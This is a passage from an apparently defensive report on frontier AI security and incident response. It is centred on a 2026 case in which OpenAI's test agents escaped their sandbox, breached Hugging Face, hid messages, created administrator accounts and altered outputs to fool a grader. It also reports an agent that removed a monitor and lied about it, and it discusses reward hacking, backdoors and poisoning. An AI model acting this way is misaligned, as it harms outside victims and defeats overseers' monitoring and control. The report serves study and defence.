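- state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state;
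- take measures to match, such as restricting access to the weights and having outsiders test its defences;
- keep up the protection until it publishes or securely deletes the weights.

The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is a sensible way to handle both open-weight developers and old models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names roughly the same attackers that RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop. A developer has to plan for foreign intelligence agencies only if it expects them to attack, which leaves much to the developer's judgment. The code also does little about models that a company uses internally and never offers in Europe. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The AI Act still applies to Meta's models in Europe, but a company that hasn't signed can choose another way to show that its security is adequate.

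Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law, SB 53, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. This makes it harder for a developer to ignore its promises, but the law doesn't say how strong the protection has to be. It also exempts startups with a powerful model and little revenue from these duties, even though such a startup might be an easier target for a thief. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law, takes effect in January 2027.

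Governments can also set conditions as customers. FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services before US federal agencies use them. It is designed to protect the government's data, so a service could pass without especially strong protection for the model weights behind it. The defence authorisation act for 2026 goes further by requiring the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and include it in contracts. A large contract gives a developer a strong reason to meet such conditions, but purchasing rules have no effect on companies that don't sell to the government, including most foreign developers.

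The cheapest approach is to share information about threats, so that when one developer recognises an attack and warns the rest, companies with small security teams benefit from the work of larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information-sharing centre for AI security under the Department of Homeland Security, like those that banks and power companies already have.

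Sharing can help suppliers too. Companies in Project Glasswing used Anthropic's Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Confidentiality terms at first restricted what they could share, but Anthropic later let them share their findings with other companies, governments and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

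A warning doesn't oblige anyone to act, and many of the flaws that Alt Security reported privately were still unfixed in November. Sharing through groups like the Frontier Model Forum can also leave out non-members, including Chinese developers, and competitors may hesitate to reveal their weaknesses to each other. Sharing works best alongside rules that require companies to fix the flaws they learn about.

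No existing rule requires every frontier developer to withstand attacks by a leading nation-state. The rules in California and the European Union also focus on protecting models, so they do much less to protect the training methods that engineers discuss on Slack.

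## How a breach is detected and contained

No developer can yet rely on keeping out the most capable states, and an insider or a misbehaving AI agent already has access. Once a breach has begun, how much the developer can still protect depends on how soon it notices and how completely it shuts the intruder out. Defenders have more time to stop the theft of model weights than of documents or passwords, because the weight files are so large that they take longer to copy.

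### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. Dividing the number of bits by the speed of the outgoing connection, in bits per second, gives the number of seconds a thief needs to copy the file out.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte | Share copied in the first hour |
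|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 45% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.5% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 0.45% |

Servers in data centres commonly have connections of 10 gigabits a second or more, so a thief who can use one at full speed may finish before anybody has read the first alert. A limit on outbound traffic, like the hardware cap that RAND includes in SL4, stretches the theft from minutes to days. A thief who uses the whole allowance for days is also easier to notice.

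A low bandwidth cap need not bother customers, because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a connection of 10 megabits a second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second. The cap would be a much bigger constraint for researchers who move checkpoints between sites.

A thief can get around the cap in several ways. Compressing each parameter to half a byte halves the transfer times in the table, usually with some loss of quality. The thief may also find a second connection that the cap doesn't cover, or carry the file out on a disk. A 10-megabyte document describing a training method takes only eight seconds to send, even at 10 megabits a second.

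At least two frontier developers say they control outbound traffic. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had set preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights and expected to tighten the limits over time. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it was restricting its research clusters to a small set of approved outside destinations, with alarms for unusual data volumes and signs of exfiltration. Neither company gave a speed, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

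Monitoring traffic volume can also reveal agents that have gone beyond their task. On 28 July, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, picked up unusual data transfers. Staff found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model they were testing, had used real outside accounts and services that its task did not require, according to OpenAI's account of external tests of its models.

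### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It switched off many of the safeguards that its commercial models have, so that the test would show the models' full ability. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began looking for answers elsewhere. They escaped the isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in a shared service it depended on. They then broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might store the solutions.

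Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's technical report of 27 July, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. All times are UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in earlier training runs reach the internet and leave notes for one another in shared storage. An internal team at OpenAI sees some of this. |
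| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage in the shared service. Responders find that agents have administrator access, take the service offline and cancel their credentials. |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt version of the service online. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
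| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents take their last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it. |
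| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | The two companies match stolen credentials, and OpenAI begins a much wider shutdown. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more checkpoint from the same family of models. |

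The delays follow from these dates:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the 27 June alert to the first theft from Hugging Face | 2 weeks |
| From resuming the tests to renewed internet access | About a day at most |
| From renewed internet access to the first theft from Hugging Face | 3 days 4½ hours |
| From the first theft to the agents' last recorded action | 2 days 9½ hours |
| From renewed internet access to OpenAI's next reported alert | 11½ days |
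| From that alert to the first stopped runs | 5½ hours |
| From Hugging Face's disclosure to the match | 4 days |
| From the match to stopping the last checkpoint | 9 days |

Hugging Face's dwell time was therefore about two and a half days. OpenAI took far longer to notice agents running on its own computers. At 10 megabits a second, the strictest limit in the earlier table, a terabyte takes just over nine days to copy. If the agents had been copying a model of that size, they could have finished before the alert of 19 July. The agents were looking for test answers, however, and OpenAI's report mentions no theft of weights.

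OpenAI had three earlier chances to stop them. In late May, the team that saw the notes and the forbidden internet access did not trigger a wider response. On 27 June, the responders correctly worked out that agents were using the shared service to communicate and to move through the network, but the on-call staff let the run continue. On 5 July, OpenAI responded quickly to what it thought was a compromised piece of software. Others in the company knew about the message board and the significance of the agents' communication, but the leaders responsible for that response did not, according to the technical report.

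The repair of 5 July would have worked better against an outside intruder, who loses access when the company rebuilds a system. Here the intruders were agents in OpenAI's own test, so when the company restarted the test, it restarted them too, and they found a new way out within about a day.

If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June and kept the tests off until it understood what the agents were doing, the July attack would probably not have happened. A brief stop might have achieved very little. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI accepted that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

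A breach can get worse after it is noticed, as happened after the alert of 19 July. In the five and a half hours before responders began halting the tests, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to stop responders from seeing what it is doing.

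On the same day, in a separate test, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Eradication has to cover leftovers like this because a different intruder may use them.

### What OpenAI shut down

Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, closed 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and stopped six groups of programs that agents had started. During the day, the company blocked ExploitGym from running. It initially denied programs in the research environment all outbound network access, and it cut off the shared service, which it later removed from that environment.

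OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face through files that responders had saved. The agents had been keeping stolen material in an outside storage account, where OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI shared the credentials with Hugging Face, the company replied that it had already revoked two of them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

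Stopping the models took longer than stopping the test. Of the two models that took part in the attack, the main one was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the prototype's family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public account of the incident to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family.

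OpenAI's only explanation is that this checkpoint had little traffic. A model in development exists as many saved copies, which different teams may be using in different experiments. Responders can stop only the copies they know about, and a rarely used one is easy to miss. Nothing suggests that this one did anything wrong, but nobody could have been sure of that while it was running. OpenAI says it is building a tool that will find and halt tests across the company by the type of agent, program or task. A complete list of running checkpoints would be a good start for any developer, and it takes little effort to keep.

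### How Hugging Face traced the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from a language model that sorted through its security signals to separate real threats from daily noise. A pattern across several signals revealed the attack, but not immediately. According to noze, several of the company's security systems had produced warnings while the attack was under way, but the warnings did not get high enough priority and nobody connected them in time.

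The attack was hard to see partly because its successful steps were hidden among thousands of failed ones. Hugging Face eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, most of which led nowhere. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

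The timing didn't help either, since about two-thirds of the actions took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had been using as a base. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes the company's report on how investigators matched these logs with its own records. Commercial models had refused to do this analysis. noze reports that the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

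GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used instead, helped investigators decode material that the agents had disguised. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and cancelling only those would not have contained the breach. Hugging Face could have cancelled every credential as a precaution, and it did begin a broader rotation, but replacing all of a company's credentials is slow and disrupts the services that depend on them.

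After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams greater access to its models for defensive work. That access may help Hugging Face in a future breach, but a company that isn't already approved can't wait for approval while it is responding to one.

### The first hour, day and week

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operator's controls during training or testing. The agencies recommend that operators test their controls by attacking them before relying on them, and send any network traffic that agents need through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. Developers can use general security guidance for stolen credentials and insiders,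 but it is less suited to copied weights.

This guidance and the events of July suggest the following order of work for each kind of breach.

| Breach | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked credential | Cancel it, end every session that used it and save the login records | Trace everything it gave access to, and cancel any other credentials stored there | Search for new accounts and other footholds, and rotate credentials more widely |
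| Copied weights | Cut outgoing connections from the affected systems and save the traffic records | Work out which checkpoint left, how much of it and where it went; secure the remaining copies | Ask websites to remove any public copies, and warn the government and likely victims |
| Insider | Save the person's access records, and let a small group from security, legal and personnel decide whether to act now or watch | Close all the person's accounts together and collect their devices | Establish what they saw and whom they told, and decide which secrets to treat as lost |
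| The developer's own agents | Stop every run of the same test and the same model, block outgoing traffic and save the logs | Cancel every credential the agents could have read, remove what they built and contact outside victims | Find every related checkpoint, search for leftover keys and keep the test off until the cause is clear |

A breach through a single leaked credential is the simplest to contain. The developer should end open sessions as well as cancel the password, because cancelling it does not always log out someone who is already using it. Anthropic could contain its contractor breach quickly because it knew which access route to close.

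Cancelling credentials one at a time can backfire if the intruder is already deep inside. In 2020, a joint advisory from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that such an intruder probably has several credentials and will switch to another or create new ones. The agents inside OpenAI on 19 July could create new administrator credentials at will, using the leftover key material. Responders then do better to find every means of access first and close them all together, provided that the intruder isn't taking anything irreplaceable in the meantime.

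After a theft of weights, responders most urgently need to know whether the thief has a complete copy. If traffic records show that no more than 45 gigabytes left, the thief has at most 4.5% of a one-terabyte model, and cutting the connection may have saved the rest. A small fragment normally won't run, though it may still reveal something about the design. If the thief has the whole file, responders need to check whether it was encrypted and whether the thief could have reached the key. If the thief has both the file and the key, containment inside the company can still protect its other models, but the remaining work involves people outside the company.

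Acting quickly against an insider can hurt the company, because closing one account warns the person to destroy evidence. OpenAI avoided giving such a warning in October by installing a camera to see who came looking for the hidden recorder.

An incident involving the developer's own agents needs the widest shutdown. The agents in the July incident had been sharing methods across separate tests, so stopping only the run that triggered an alert would have left other agents running with the same knowledge. Developers could also monitor agents more closely on tasks that no model has solved, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

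### Stopping at once or preserving evidence

Responders often have to choose between stopping an intruder and learning what the intruder did. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of an attacker's program or key, and rebuilding it also wipes the disk. Some intruders also react to being cut off. The 2012 version of NIST's guide gives the example of a malicious program that destroys a computer's data when it loses its connection.

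But the same guide warns that a company that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the intruder uses the company's systems to attack others. OpenAI let its agents continue on 27 June because staff saw no need to stop them, not because they wanted to gather evidence. The attack on Hugging Face still shows why NIST gives this warning.

A common middle course is to disconnect a machine from the network but leave it switched on, then copy its memory and disk before rebuilding it. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July when it took the shared service offline but kept its storage. Saving evidence was even more useful on 20 July, when deleting the contents of the agents' outside storage account would have destroyed the credentials that linked the two investigations.

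When an intruder is stealing model weights, how long responders can watch before cutting the connection depends on its speed. At 10 gigabits a second, the intruder can copy 7.5% of a one-terabyte model every minute, so responders should cut the connection first and investigate afterwards. At 10 megabits a second, they could watch for an hour and lose less than half a percent of the model. Limits on outbound traffic therefore also give investigators more time to watch the intruder.

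The conflict is smaller when the intruder is the developer's own agent. The developer normally records the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, so it can stop the agent without losing most of the evidence. It can also stop all the agents at once, so none is left running to react. This approach works only if the agents can't change the records. In July, some of the agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

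A developer has little reason to delay containment when an alert involves its own agents. If the alert proves false, the developer has usually lost only some computing time and can run the test again.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI changed its alarm procedures after July. Software now examines the actions and written reasoning, or chain of thought, of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software identifies worrying activity. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the run.

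The most important change is that uncertainty is now a reason to stop a run. In June, the staff on call knew that the activity was real but let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. However, staff could make the same mistake again if OpenAI lets them dismiss an alert because they judge the activity real but harmless.

The rules would have helped on 19 July, assuming they apply to alerts from ordinary security tools as well as alerts from the software that reads agents' reasoning. An ordinary security tool raised an alert at 12:03. If staff had paused the tests within an hour, the pause would have come about an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

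In an hour, a thief transferring data at 10 gigabits a second could still copy the weights of a one-terabyte model four times over. The hour also starts only when the software detects something, which may be well after the activity began. The rules protect weights reasonably well only if outbound traffic is also tightly limited.

OpenAI claimed in August that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has since tested this prediction by replaying the recorded activity from July with the new safeguards on, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to step in before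 the agents reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

The test makes the claim more credible, but the test was easy. OpenAI had improved its monitoring by studying this same incident, so a good result doesn't show how well the system would detect something unfamiliar. OpenAI also ran the test itself. Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that carried out the outside investigation in August, explained that the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

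The 30-hour figure also doesn't quite match OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents reached the internet more than three days before the breach. It seems to be measured from a later escape, perhaps one on the night of 9 July. If so, an even better system would have raised the alarm a day or two sooner. The replay also can't show how people would have responded to the warning.

On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training got onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That was long enough to copy a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Under the August rules, staff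 should have paused the model about two hours earlier.

The model only contacted an outside chatbot, according to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*. Still, the incident suggests that OpenAI had improved its detection faster than its ability to act on an alarm. Developers should test the off switch as often as the alarm, including with the automatic system disabled, so that staff know how to stop a run by hand.

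Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. It worked in the July incident because the agents were open about their reasoning. One wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered doing it anyway. But research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the risk of models learning to hide their intentions. By October, OpenAI had also added probes that detect patterns in a model's internal activity and don't depend on what the model writes.

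Agents can also interfere with alarms. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol had suppressed automatic Slack alerts to its security team. The agent had applied an earlier instruction not to send the team Slack messages. In a separate case, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring tool from a user's code and then denied it, according to The Vanguard USA. Both incidents happened during coding work rather than an escape, but an agent that can edit an alarm's code can turn it off, whether or not it intends to hide anything.

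When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it barred its frontier models from using the internet during training until it has stronger safeguards. Containment then depends less on a quick human response, because an agent that escapes its sandbox still has to find a connection to the outside world. The ban also makes some research harder, because models can't learn to use live websites.

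## How systems and models are returned to use

After a breach, a developer must decide when its systems are fit to use again. In most cases, this depends on repairing computers. A frontier AI developer may also have to decide whether it can trust a model, because an intruder could have altered it or because the model itself was the intruder, as at OpenAI in July 2026.

### A repair that lasted less than two days

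OpenAI's first repair failed within two days. After taking the compromised shared service offline on 5 July, engineers rebuilt it, withdrew a credential that many research programs had shared, blocked the paths that agents had exploited and limited the requests that agents could make. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Early that afternoon, it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, according to OpenAI's technical report. But agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

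The engineers had closed the routes they knew about, but the service still connected the agents' isolated environment to other systems, and the agents found another flaw in it that could let them out. They also had the same reason to escape as before, and the repair did little to stop them cooperating through the service. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave each other messages there and were doing so again.

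A better check would have been to have agents deliberately attack the rebuilt service before the tests resumed, because three failed attempts to get out are weak evidence that it will stop the thousands that will follow.

The failure on 19 July had a different cause. Agents regained administrator access with leftover key material. On 13 July, earlier agents had stolen the key that the service used to sign administrator credentials. Anyone who holds such a key can make new credentials, so cancelling the old ones achieves little until the company also replaces the key. OpenAI had not replaced the key because it did not yet know about the second intrusion.

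Eradication has to cover the accounts an intruder used and anything else that can create access, such as signing keys and the right to reset passwords.

### The second recovery

After 20 July, OpenAI rebuilt far more. It wiped the machines it knew agents had compromised and installed clean software on them. It also began rebuilding the whole group of servers they belonged to, along with the group's database and storage. Research programs now had to run inside small virtual machines, which separate a program more strongly from the computer underneath.

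Rebuilding a system, unlike cleaning it, removes footholds that nobody has found. But the rebuilt system is only as clean as the copies it comes from. On 9 July, agents had begun replacing a trusted package of test software in the shared service's storage with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program had run the substitute. Rebuilding a machine from a package like that would reinstall the intruder's code.

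OpenAI moved the suspect family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies it found in their original locations and began rekeying the checkpoints, which means encrypting them again with a new key so that the old one no longer opens them. Rekeying is a sensible precaution when an intruder may have read the old key, but it cannot protect copies already taken. It also doesn't change how a model behaves, so it mattered that OpenAI also halted all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives.

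OpenAI's 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), explains that the company first paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately and let tasks resume one at a time. Safety and alignment research had priority for the new environments. A significant number of tasks involving Astra, then OpenAI's next flagship model, were still waiting in mid-August.

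Hugging Face's recovery was more ordinary because it did not have to decide what to do with the attacking model. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. In its disclosure of 16 July, it said it had verified that its published packages and software images were clean. For public models and datasets, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The check was necessary, because OpenAI later found that an agent had changed code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories and proposed the change for adoption, although nobody accepted it.

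### Why the model was also suspect

Much of a modern model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a model gets a high score by cheating, training makes it more likely to cheat.

OpenAI found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for gaining access they were not meant to have. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a good score. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a test website's post, but the page had no control for doing so. The agent took over the machine it was running on, changed the time from there and was rewarded for it.

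OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from past training and found that such cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. Unauthorised probing of computer systems also rose during one of the runs behind the prototype. In that run, the overall rate of improper messages between agents stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

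Some of the prototype's training also took place while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the compromised service. The model therefore learned partly from a broken environment, and rebuilding the server does not remove habits from its weights. The agents that found the new way to exchange messages on 8 July were running this prototype.

A developer could try to keep such a model and control it from outside. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise other systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. That may still not be enough at scale. If a model tried this in one task out of 100, a 100-fold reduction would leave 100 attempts in a million tasks.

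Models derived from the prototype are suspect for the same reason. A model that starts from the prototype's weights inherits its behavior, at least initially. A model trained on the prototype's outputs may also pick up some of that behavior, even if the outputs look harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They made a model favor owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to favor owls too. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so filtering out visibly bad examples is least reliable when both models come from the same family.

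### Checking whether anyone altered a model

The prototype developed its unwanted behavior during OpenAI's own training. An outside attacker might instead change the weights, the training data or the code, and the developer would need a way to detect the change.

The simplest method is to sign files. A program calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and the developer signs the hash with a private key. Before using the file, a computer recalculates the hash and checks the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. It signs a list of hashes covering every file in a model, so replacing any one file invalidates the signature. By then, NVIDIA had begun signing models in its public catalogue.

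A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the model was sound at the time. If an attacker poisons the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model like any other. An attacker who steals the signing key can also sign an altered file, much as the agents in July used a stolen key to make credentials that the service accepted. Developers should therefore keep the key in separate hardware and record each signature where an intruder on the training system cannot edit the record.

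For each checkpoint, the developer keeps a provenance record of the data, code and settings that produced it, the checkpoint it started from and who approved the run. If investigators later discover that a data supplier was compromised, they can find every model that used its data. Without these records, they may have to treat all recent models as suspect.

The records also help developers choose a known-good checkpoint, one saved before the trouble began, which can be much earlier than it first appears. OpenAI confirmed a serious compromise of its shared service on 5 July. Its later investigation traced the agents' first message there to 12 May and the first unexpected file to 20 April. Those events involved several separate runs, and the first file may have been harmless. But a developer that dated the trouble from 5 July and restored the previous day's checkpoint could have chosen one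 saved seven to eleven weeks too late.

Returning to an earlier version of a model means losing any training done since. OpenAI made a similar choice, without a breach, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. According to the Wall Street Journal article quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through new reinforcement learning. This avoids paying to train the base model again, and it should work if the problem arose after that model was trained.

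A developer that has to retrain a model from scratch usually cannot detect tampering in the old weights by comparing them with the new ones. Large training runs spread their arithmetic over thousands of chips, and small differences in timing and rounding produce different weights even when the code and data are the same.

Inspecting the training data is hard because an attacker needs to poison only a small part of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. The number was roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest saw over 20 times as much data as the smallest. Their backdoor only made the model write gibberish, and nobody knows whether more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant. If 250 such documents were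 hidden among a billion, a random check of one million would have about a 22% chance of including at least one.

The alternative is to look for a backdoor in the finished model. Ordinary safety training is a poor way to remove one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived further safety training. Training on examples chosen to provoke bad behaviour made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so the backdoor became harder to detect.

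Methods that examine a model's internal activity have done better. In an April 2024 follow-up, Anthropic built simple detectors for these models that ranked a case where the model was about to misbehave above a normal case more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and they warned that deception that arises naturally might look different inside a model.

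*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model without needing to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner can extract fragments of those examples and test them as possible triggers. It needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less well when the hidden behaviour varies, as subtle sabotage of code would.

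Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that would be practically impossible to find by testing the model's answers. A clean scan is useful evidence, but good records and a checkpoint from before the intrusion are better.

### Who decided to restart, and on what evidence

OpenAI made three decisions to resume training after the July attack.

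| What stopped | What OpenAI did before restarting | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks in the summer | Strengthened and attacked its research environments, and extended monitoring | A description of the new safeguards, on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Ran smaller training runs and tests to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards | The kind of evidence it wanted, in August, and the restart date, in *Path to Astra*, in September |
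| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, from 20 September to 1 October | Had teams of agents try to escape, then fixed what they found | The kinds of weakness they found, on 23 October |

In the August announcement, OpenAI said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting the largest run, but it did not say how much would be enough or who would judge it. For work that resumed, it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so the company had to give up some research capacity to restart.

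The August checks did not prevent a research model from getting onto the internet through a configuration error just over three weeks after the largest run resumed. This led to the September pause.

OpenAI tested its repairs more convincingly the second time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company's agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries that should have separated them. Some of the flaws the agents found were in widely used software, and others were OpenAI's own configuration mistakes. The company fixed them, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training after an 11-day pause.

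OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". There could still be a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The easy route would be tolerable only if someone could stop the agent in time, and the automatic shutdown had just failed in September. A later model may also find routes that these agents missed. Training without live internet access reduces the danger, but the agents reached the internet during the tests, so OpenAI still needed to test its barriers by attacking them.

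Outsiders had little chance to judge OpenAI's decision to resume training beforehand. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* appeared three weeks after training resumed. By then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, the evaluators that investigated the July attack, had reported other weaknesses from an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

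Anthropic took a narrower approach after its models broke into outside systems. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. Like OpenAI, it made the decision itself. A partial pause is reasonable if the company knows that the fault lies in particular environments, such as the misconfigured one behind Anthropic's incidents. The company could then reasonably restart once someone has checked the isolation of each environment, including those run by contractors. OpenAI had better reason to stop everything in September, because a model had escaped from infrastructure that the company had only just strengthened.

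OpenAI has since made its internal process more formal. In its August technical report, it promised to specify who can pause work after an incident and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review between research and internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, wording that leaves the company a good deal of choice.

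Florida's attorney general wants to limit that choice. In September, he asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards, according to Mowshowitz.

### A written safety case before training continues

On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a more demanding condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them a "north star" and accepts that it will be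 hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for those industries.

Its guidelines start with training. Developers should check tasks for flaws that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to stop writing down its bad intentions while still acting on them.

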